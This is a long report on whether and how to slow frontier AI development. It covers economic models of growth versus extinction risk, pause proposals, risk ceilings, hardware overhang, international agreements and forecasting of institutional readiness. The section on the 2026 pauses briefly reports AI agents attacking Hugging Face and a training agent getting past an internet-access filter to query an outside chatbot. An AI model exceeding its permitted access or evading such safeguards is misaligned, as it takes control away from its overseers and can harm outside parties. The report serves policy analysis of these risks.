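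That is a guess about public opinion, and people may answer a strange question differently after thinking about it. Bostrom's paper also says that what people want may not match their narrow interests, because they may misunderstand those interests or care about their grandchildren. He expects concern for other people to roughly cancel out, since the young also want their parents and grandparents to live. But that argument works only for relatives who already exist, and nothing obvious cancels out a wish for humanity to continue.

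Haggstrom's second point is that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a step. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss this. Someone could reply that nobody consented to ageing either, and that a majority of healthy people might vote to let the sick die waiting. But most societies don't let a surgeon operate without consent simply because the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy, and Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery leaves out consent.

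Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom answer critics by saying that he only calculated what one moral view implies. Whether or not that criticism is fair, a politician who cites the paper as proof that AI development should speed up would be misusing it.

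### Economists on growth and extinction

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) uses an economic model to examine when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the model, as Bostrom describes it, AI raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to run it. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer.

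In a simple model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and the planner can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. Stopping is best once a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption, because the 1 per cent risk of extinction then outweighs the 10 per cent gain in consumption. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today.

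| When income doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to | Run AI for | Consumption rises | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a half | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| a quarter | 4.5 years | by 57% | 4% |

The two rows differ only in people's taste for money, and economists consider both tastes reasonable. In the second row, people soon have most of what money can usefully buy, so they become unwilling to risk their lives for more. Jones finds that the tolerable risk is much greater if AI also reduces mortality, because people who already have plenty of money still want more years to enjoy it. The prospect of longer lives also drives Bostrom's results.

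In Jones's model, the planner gains nothing from waiting because the yearly danger never falls. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include safety progress during a pause. According to an August 2025 correction to the post, its code had found only the best answer among nearby options, not the best overall. The repaired code showed that some pause was best in some cases. Calculations like these can turn a mistake into precise-looking advice, and few policymakers could spot the mistake.

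Discounting the future can also have opposite effects in different models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs the faster growth that might follow an AI takeover against the extinction it might cause. If the planner discounts the future, immediate growth may be worth having even when extinction at some later date is certain, because discounting gives the later catastrophe less weight. In Bostrom's simpler models, discounting is a reason to wait, because the danger comes immediately at launch while the main reward, which discounting shrinks, is spread over centuries.

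Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell, makes a more hopeful argument. Rich societies spend a larger share of their income on staying alive, because they value another year of life more than another car. In Bostrom's summary, this implies that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it made the next few years more dangerous.

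Suppose the dangerous period would last 60 years at a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year. The chance of surviving it is about 74 per cent. If faster growth halves the period but raises the yearly hazard to 0.8 per cent, the chance rises to about 79 per cent. If the yearly hazard doubles to 1 per cent, the gain disappears. This would happen if the danger came from each new invention and not from the time between inventions, because doubling the speed would bring the same inventions in half the time.

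The launch of superintelligence is mostly a danger of that second kind, so this is a weaker argument for hurrying AI than for growth in general. The argument also holds only if societies use their wealth to protect themselves. The United States is far richer than it was in 1962, but it still has no public official with clear authority to stop a dangerous training run.

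## Could a deliberate slowdown buy readiness?

Most calls to slow AI down used to come from outside the companies building it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company agreed. In September 2026 a call came from inside the industry, when Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) urged companies to improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said they supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

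### What people would do with the time

The letter is mainly about making a slowdown possible. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), it urges the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Someone who is unsure whether AI should slow down could therefore still sign it.

Amodei wants AI progress to slow. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* says he would use the time to run the companies more carefully, align models with human values, find out what happens inside them, and test them for longer. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those early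 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He suggested instead that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

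*How to Pace the US Frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) offers four ways to slow American AI companies. The companies could pause improvements and use all their computing power to serve customers. They could reserve at least 70 per cent of their computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. They could do their AI research with nine-month-old models. Or outside assessors could hold each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe below a limit, such as 1 per cent a month.

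The project's international proposal, Plan A, is much slower. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) goes further on the first step. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

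In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, with advanced chips kept where treaty members can monitor them. They suggest making it illegal to own even nine of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. They would use some of the time gained to look for ways to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that today's researchers can solve alignment.

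The campaign group ControlAI also wants a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, its head, Andrea Miotti (2026), urges governments to act before there is another warning. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with three colleagues, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years while countries build institutions that can manage it. It gives institutions a much larger share of the time than Amodei does.

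Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". If AI will decide which country dominates the world, a country that slows down alone helps its rival. But the same belief gives both countries a motive to accept a limit that binds them equally, provided each can check that the other is complying. Alberto also reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had combined it with tighter limits on China's access to chips, so Beijing may object to those limits more than to slowing down.

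Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he gave Meta's delay as an example. The delay shows that a company can hold back a product without a treaty or a law. But delaying a release does not address Amodei's main worry, which is AI that helps build its successors.

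### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some training in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and, for two weeks, suspended some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its internal controls and paused work on Astra that did not meet them. These pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after restarting the large run.

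On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would also pause all other training of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause therefore had no fixed end, and OpenAI itself would decide when the condition was met.

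Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause. The company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

A few weeks may be long enough for a company to repair its own controls, but a government needs far longer to pass a law or hire inspectors.

Amodei's newer measures would also add little time at first. He has committed Anthropic to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that using it throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60- to 90-day period that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. In Lifland's model, a six-week delay to a pretraining run (the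 first and largest stage of training) would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued, though he thinks the model slightly understates this. For comparison, New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year after the governor signed it.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

A government might want to promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and not to delay AI so much that a rival catches up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines when a government can keep both promises. The answer depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

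Gan's scenario starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. The AI Futures Project estimated that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, so Gan allows every advance to come up to 12 months late, extending the scenario to as much as 30 months.

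Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If every chip worked on safety, each halving would take about 2.94 months:

$$\log_2 57.3 \approx 5.84, \qquad 5.84 \times 2.94 \approx 17.2 \text{ months}$$

That fits into 30 months with room to spare. But if safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, the 17.2 months grow, and they reach 30 when productivity falls to

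$$\frac{17.2}{30} \approx 0.57$$

of the assumed value. A government that can't rule out a lower figure can't guarantee both promises, whatever rules it writes.

Productivity at 0.57 of the assumed value is still too low, because it leaves no chips for building AI. Gan therefore describes a plan in which, for the first year, the company uses all its computing power for safety research. It then develops AI at the original pace, a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety research. The company can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At exactly 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. The plan also leaves customers with no service for 30 months. Gan doesn't establish whether another plan would work at productivity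 levels between 0.57 and 0.69.

The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the results follow from its views. For example, the assumed productivity comes from the project's guess that outside risk assessment would cut the danger from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treats this as the effect of a one-year pause, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of the later danger. The 0.57 figure stays the same even if the starting risk is much lower than 75 per cent, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

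This model represents the rival only as a 12-month deadline. The real deadline might be much shorter if spies stole the leader's methods.

A ceiling also limits risk less than it seems to. Gan's works out at about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, but if all three stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent. The plan's total risk is much lower only because its monthly risk is far below the ceiling most of the time.

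If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with dangerous systems. Gan's work is also relevant to Bostrom's case for a late pause. If safety lessons stay useful and researchers learn the same amount each month, a year's pause works best at the start. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early lessons become obsolete, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months.

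### The stockpile of chips

The oldest objection to slowing down is that it would create a hardware overhang, a stock of spare chips that AGI could use once it arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023. He thought short timelines with a slow takeoff would be safest, because an early AGI would have fewer spare chips to use and people would have more time to adapt.

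*Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives several replies. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might soon discover how to run a thousand better ones on the same chips. Training a model may also take far more chips than running it, so many chips would become free as soon as training ended. And building powerful AI sooner doesn't teach anyone how to make it care about people. The page adds that Altman undermined his own argument about the overhang by going on to build much more hardware. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres. The criticism of Altman is fair, but the overhang could still be real.

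Gan's equations give an idea of its size. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If all development stops for $P$ years and then resumes at full speed, the 18-month takeoff shrinks to $T$ years, where

$$2^{T} = 1 + \frac{2^{1.5} - 1}{2^{P}}$$

| Length of pause | Computing power at restart | Takeoff after restart |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1× | 18 months |
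| 1 year | 4× | 11 months |
| 2 years | 16× | 6.5 months |
| 5 years | 1,024× | 1 month |

A five-year pause that ended abruptly would leave institutions about a month to respond to changes that would otherwise have taken a year and a half. Computing power might grow more slowly during the pause, though, because companies that couldn't train new models would have less reason to buy chips. The restart could also be controlled. In Gan's plan, the company uses the extra chips for safety research and develops AI no faster than before. The overhang is therefore a strong argument against a pause only if there are no rules for what follows.

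People also disagree about whether a fast restart is dangerous in itself. In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company later passes through the most dangerous stages more quickly. This result assumes that a given advance is equally risky at any speed. People who worry about an overhang usually think rapid advances are more dangerous, because they leave less time to notice mistakes.

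### The lead, and who inherits it

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival that starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped, the rival would need a year to catch up, because about four-fifths of its early progress comes from copying, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

A complete stop for Amodei's "year or two" would use up that lead. He instead proposes slower progress, along with measures to hold China back. In Gan's model, halving how fast the rival copies adds about three months to the time it needs, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds just over one month. Better security may therefore help more than chip controls, but neither would add a second year to the lead.

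How a country slows down also matters. In the next table, the rival races throughout unless it has agreed to stop. The risk is the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe.

| What the leading country does | Risk to the world |
|---|---|
| Races | 80% |
| Keeps to a monthly risk ceiling | 97% |
| Does AI research with older models | 87% |
| Uses 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% |
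| Stops for a year and works on safety | 29% |
| Stops for a year with the rival | 27% |

The ceiling makes the leader's AI somewhat safer, but it slows development mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous. The rival can then catch up, building equally powerful AI with less safety research. A pause at the start avoids this because it happens while both countries' systems are still fairly weak.

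All these figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from both. If the rival continues anyway, a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 79 per cent risk instead of 7 per cent. The size of the benefit therefore depends mostly on what the winner could do to protect everyone else, which nobody knows. Lifland's project has also turned against slowing AI through company-by-company safety assessments for now, and prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research.

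Careful companies face the same problem within their own country. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow its own pace but none can slow the others, and that investors have already bet on speed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played rival companies and chose between safe and unsafe development for about ten rounds on average. Falling behind made unsafe choices more likely. A company that slows down alone may therefore lose its lead and then become less cautious, though volunteers in a short game have much less at stake than executives.

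A deliberate slowdown would buy more time if every company followed the same rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that three competing companies would finish the race in 18 months. It estimates that limiting the computing power each used for research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent. If only one company follows the rule, the others slow down less and much of the benefit disappears. The model can't show that companies are racing this hard, because Gan chose the strength of competition to match the assumed 18 months. It also leaves out China. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that a rule chosen without considering a foreign rival would let that rival overtake after about 14 months.

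Companies might still slow down without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyses two self-interested firms and finds that when the danger is high enough, only slowing down together is stable. At intermediate levels of danger, racing is stable too, so the outcome may depend on what each firm expects the other to do. Public promises by Altman and Amodei could matter a great deal in that case, though much less if either man thought the danger was small.

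### Making a pause hold between countries

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, with no inspectors to check. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed, with a long series of tests that included the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but took until the following April to begin a large series in the atmosphere.

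Gan studies this problem of response time in an agreement where two countries stop improving their AI for three years but continue their safety research. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a rival that cheats later can overtake the leader faster. It needs 12 months if it cheats on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. As warning time shrinks, each side needs more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits.

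In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. It also can't start at the original cost if the rival has as much computing power as the leader. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement in the main example lasts 25.5 months. Gan chose the costs and payoffs for illustration, so these durations are not forecasts, but they are far below the five years that Plan A requires.

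The amount of monitoring in the example would catch only about 32 per cent of violations in time. That is enough to deter a country that decides purely by comparing payoffs, but it would satisfy few governments. An American president would find it hard to defend a treaty under which about two in three violations succeed.

A threat to restart may not be believable either. If the risk is 75 per cent, as the AI Futures Project estimates, racing at the start of the pause is so dangerous that the leader would do better to let the rival cheat. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. The people most afraid of AI, who have the strongest reason to want an agreement, would therefore find it hardest to enforce one by threatening to race.

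Transformative AI is getting closer because computing power keeps growing. A treaty that froze both the number of chips and the training of new models would largely stop this progress and prevent an overhang of computing power. But it would affect every business that wants to use more AI, and it would need inspectors in chip factories as well as data centres.

A better precedent than 1958 came in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, as *Who Can Say No?* notes. Counting chips would be the easier part of verifying an AI slowdown, and inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. Governments still have a reason to try, because no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes.

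### Would the time go into institutions?

Under these proposals, safety researchers would get most of the extra time. Amodei mentions public deliberation, but his detailed plans are for work inside AI companies. Gan's models do not include courts, legislators or unemployment offices. A slowdown could therefore achieve its safety aims and still leave governments almost as unready as before.

Amodei's argument that 2023 was too early is also about research. The models of 2023 may have been poor subjects for studying deception, but Congress could have hired inspectors or given an official the power to halt a training run without better models. In the more than three years since, it has done neither. Legislators might work faster now that AI has attacked real companies, but their record since 2023 is a reason not to assume that governments will use extra time to prepare.

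Deadlines that can be postponed are especially easy to waste. In 2005 Congress required more secure identity cards for domestic flights from 2008, but after repeated postponements officials only began enforcing the rule in May 2025. By contrast, governments and companies faced a fixed deadline to repair computers before the year 2000, when old programs might have misread the date, and they repaired a huge number in time. An AI pause that politicians can extend is more like the identity card rule, and voters might press them less to act if there were fewer alarming new models to worry about.

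Enforcing a slowdown would itself build some readiness. Under Plan A, governments would have to register computing power, audit data centres and restrict training to approved sites. This would give them inspectors, legal authority over developers and regular contact with a rival, three of the things they lack today. A voluntary slowdown would not automatically create any of these, and neither kind would help people who lose their jobs.

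Governments would also need inspectors before they could enforce a pause meant to give them time to find inspectors. For that reason, "Pacing the Frontier" is more practical than it first looks. Governments can develop ways to track chips and check training runs while AI companies keep working, so that these tools are ready if governments later decide to slow development.

Before a pause starts, its members would have to agree on what counts as forbidden research, how many chips they may add, what happens to members that cheat, and how the pause ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers ending restrictions once countries have set up a joint AI project. If the agreement requires a particular country to take part in that project, that country gains considerable influence over how long the restrictions last.

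Tying the restart to institutions would create the same difficulty. If AI development could resume only after Congress had set up a regulator, senators who wanted the pause to last could block the regulator. A fixed date such as 2040 would prevent that, but the pause would then end whether or not anyone was ready, and companies would know in advance when to have their chips in place.

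## How could a judgement about the timing be tested?

A rule that AI development may restart once institutions are ready depends on a good test for readiness. The claim that AI is coming too early also needs a test, because almost any news seems to confirm it. Someone could take it as evidence of an unprepared government if Congress passes no AI law, or if it rushes one through after an accident. To make the claim testable, people who hold it have to predict something observable and specify a level, a date and a probability.

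The claim that institutions will fall short of some standard is fairly easy to test. It is much harder to test whether a later arrival would be better, because AI will arrive only once and nobody will see what would have happened if it had come later.

### Indicators of readiness

Metaculus has tried to quantify readiness. At a workshop in November 2024, participants assumed that AGI would arrive in 2030 and wrote down three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before its arrival. They debated the questions, then each divided ten points among them. Of the eight questions that scored highest, two tied for first place (Hickman, 2025, *Announcing Indexes*). One was whether the law would require developers to follow their safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent. The other was whether there would be a public list of AI safety incidents.

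Metaculus's *AGI Readiness Index* combines forecasts on its questions into a weighted average between −100 and 100. Metaculus invites readers to dispute the weights, and Hickman admits that the weights in such an index can be "vibes-based". Metaculus also runs a 40-question index of threats to American democracy, so readers can follow forecasts of readiness and political fragility side by side.

An average can hide a fatal gap. Imagine an index with equal weights for the five parts of readiness, from noticing a danger to absorbing economic shocks. If four are certain to work and the power to stop a developer is certain to be missing, the index stands at

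$$\frac{4 \times 100 - 100}{5} = 60$$

That looks like a respectable score for a country that can't stop a dangerous training run.

Separate indicators avoid this problem. The table below is an illustration, and its thresholds and dates are not established standards.

| Indicator | Threshold | Deadline | Expected if AI is coming too early | Expected if institutions are keeping up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
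| Typical time from a serious AI incident to official notice | 7 days | End of 2028 | A month or more | A week or less |
| Leading American developers whose outside auditors see all the evidence and can report to a regulator | 4 of 5 | End of 2028 | One at most, by invitation | Four or five, by law |
| An American official with the legal power to halt a training run | In force | End of 2029 | No such power, or courts block it | In force, and officials have practised using it |
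| US-China channel for AI incidents | Both sides answer unannounced tests within 24 hours | End of 2027 | One side ignores the tests or suspends the channel | Both answer |
| Government tests of the most capable models | Finished before a company uses the model to build its successor | End of 2028 | Tests come later or not at all | Tests come first |
| Newly made advanced chips that inspectors can locate | 80% | End of 2030 | Under 20% | Over 80% |
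| Support for workers who lose their jobs to AI | Half receive money within four weeks | End of 2029 | Most wait for months | Most get it within four weeks |

The thresholds are demanding but not absurd. The Australian government waited 84 days for its report on the Medicare intrusion. A week would be a great improvement, but New York's new law allows even less time.

The deadlines are the weakest part, because they have to come before transformative AI does, and forecasts of its arrival can shift quickly. Between July and late October 2026, the central date on Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from October 2032 to November 2030. A chip inspectorate that opened in December 2030 would be 22 months early by the July forecast and a month late by the October one. Someone who expects decisive AI in 2027 would consider most of the table irrelevant and would need one with earlier dates.

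### Keeping score

People on both sides can attach probabilities to each row and later compare them with what happened. The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result:

$$\text{score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

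For the row about halting a training run, a pessimist might give a 20 per cent chance that an official will have that power by the end of 2029, and an optimist 60 per cent.

| | Pessimist (20%) | Optimist (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| The power is in force | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| It is not | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by stating the probability they actually believe. If the pessimist believes 20 per cent and says so, she expects a score of 0.16. If she exaggerates and says zero, she expects 0.2.

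If the pessimist and the optimist used these probabilities for all seven rows, the pessimist would have the better total when institutions met two thresholds or fewer, and the optimist when they met three or more. The less accurate forecaster could still win by luck. Even if 20 per cent were exactly right for every row and the rows were independent, institutions would meet three or more thresholds about 15 per cent of the time. The rows are not independent, since one president who dislikes regulation could cause institutions to miss four of the thresholds, so the table contains fewer than seven independent tests.

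Some indicators are much more informative than others. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks looking for good ones with two groups who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and two subject experts, and the other group consisted of experts who were worried. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would probably be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change each group's mind about the risk by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turned this search into a method in which experts build a network of questions and estimate how much each answer would change the probability of the final outcome.

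For example, a person who is 60 per cent sure that AI will arrive before institutions are ready might say she would drop to 30 per cent if a law gave an official the power to halt AI training by 2029, and rise to 70 per cent otherwise. (These figures are consistent if she gives the law a 25 per cent chance, because 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 70 = 60.) If she would move only to 59 or 61, she would learn almost nothing from the indicator and should choose another. Writing the numbers down beforehand also makes it harder for her to decide later that the law never mattered.

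### Comparing early and late arrival

The indicators can show whether institutions are ready, but not whether a later arrival would be better. The most direct attempt to test that uses conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens.

Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) has a separate forecast for each period in which AGI might arrive. In November 2025 the page gave a 28 per cent risk of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives in the 2030s, 16 per cent for 2040 to 2059, and 15 per cent for the rest of the century. It gave 50 per cent for 2025 to 2029, but that may be only the website's default value, since the page showed the same figure for a period that had already ended.

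Eli Lifland had started a discussion of the same subject in *Forecasting thread* (2022). He put the risk at 60 per cent for arrival between 2025 and 2030, falling by five points per period to 45 per cent after 2060. He thought more time would mostly help technical safety research. He was unsure whether it would help governments and companies coordinate, because the developers leading later might care less about safety. Readers who added forecasts disagreed far more about how dangerous AI is than about the effect of the date. They mostly agreed that later was safer, but their estimates of the risk for arrival between 2025 and 2030 ranged from 3 to 99 per cent.

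The difference between two conditional forecasts does not measure the benefit of waiting. On the Metaculus figures, AGI would be 12 points safer in the 2040s or 2050s than in the 2030s, but worlds where it arrives later may also differ in other ways that affect safety. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives a medical example of the same problem. People with high levels of vitamin D die less often than others partly because they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, so the gap in death rates overstates what giving everyone vitamin D would achieve.

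Early arrival also tends to go with fast takeoff, since AI that is easy to build is likely to come soon and then improve quickly. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that fast progress is dangerous whatever year it happens, because fitting five years of progress into one could skip the smaller accidents that would otherwise lead governments to regulate.

The comparison can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent after a fast takeoff and 10 per cent after a slow one, and the date itself makes no difference.

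| | Chance of a fast takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives early | 80% | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42% |
| AGI arrives late because it was hard to build | 30% | 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22% |
| AGI could have arrived early, but governments held it back | 80% | 42% |

If late arrival were nearly always due to difficulty, a forecaster who knew all this would correctly give 42 per cent for early arrival and 22 per cent for late arrival. A government that delayed AI because it took the 20-point gap to be the benefit of delay would gain nothing.

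The error can also go the other way. If the most likely cause of late arrival were a war over Taiwan, late arrival would look dangerous even if a peaceful delay were very helpful. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example of a society that chooses its policies by betting on conditional outcomes and makes the wrong choice for this kind of reason.

### Asking about a policy

Forecasts about a particular policy come closer to measuring an effect, because they can hold more of the other conditions constant. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.25 per cent assuming that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza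 virus. Under the same assumption, the median fell to 0.4 per cent if AI models had strong safeguards and companies that sell synthetic DNA were legally required to screen customers and orders. In the experts' judgement, these measures would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

This comparison is much more useful than comparing 2028 with 2040, because it keeps the AI's capability the same and changes only the safeguards. Some confounding can remain, because a country that passes a DNA screening law may also have better hospitals and more careful laboratories, and an expert might unconsciously take those into account.

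Forecasters could answer a similar question about timing, using a specific rule such as Amodei's 60- to 90-day waiting period. They could estimate the risk of catastrophe if Congress passes the rule by a few votes, and again if Congress rejects it by a few votes. The worlds on either side of such a close vote should be much alike, apart from the rule. Choosing the policy by lottery would isolate the rule's effect better, but no legislature will set superintelligence policy that way, and an experiment on five companies would be too small to show much.

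All these methods measure what forecasters believe. They correct a mistake in how people read the forecasts, but the forecasts can still be wrong.

### How forecasters have done

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers when *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* was written. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and subject experts 8.6 per cent, so their Brier scores on that question are 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

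The institute has found similar misses since. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI system of 2026 to solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems, and the best system of 2030 to solve 33 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. Based on that result, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* states that the institute's median expert underestimates progress. A reader objected that the set had only 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three of them, so GPT-5.2 had added just two. That is a good reason to give this one result little weight.

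But the pattern does not depend on those problems. Biologists and biosecurity experts mostly thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. In a spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year with an 80 per cent success rate. Anthropic's Mythos almost reached the median forecast three days before the survey closed.

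Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about physical work, overestimating what people could do with AI's help. A nonprofit called Active Site ran an eight-week trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory to test whether AI would help them with tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions beforehand and reported them in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even though they knew the work best. Their median forecast was that 40 per cent of the novices with AI would succeed, compared with 16 per cent for the superforecasters.

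| What people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems solved by the best AI in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Novices with AI who complete three core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5% |
| Cost in 2024 of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $3.50 | $7.50 |
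| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 | 0.6 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The first two rows and the last two give experts' forecasts, and the row about novices combines forecasts from experts and superforecasters. These forecasters underestimated what AI would do on a computer and overestimated what it would do in laboratories and factories. If that pattern continues, dangerous capabilities will appear inside AI companies earlier than the median forecast, and hospitals and offices will change later than forecast. The sample is small, though, and the novices used models from mid-2025.

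Two other results from the 2022 tournament limit how useful a track record is for judging the timing. Individual forecasters beat neither a simple rule that assumed nothing would change nor one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but it still did not clearly beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so copying the views of the best forecasters cannot settle the argument over timing.

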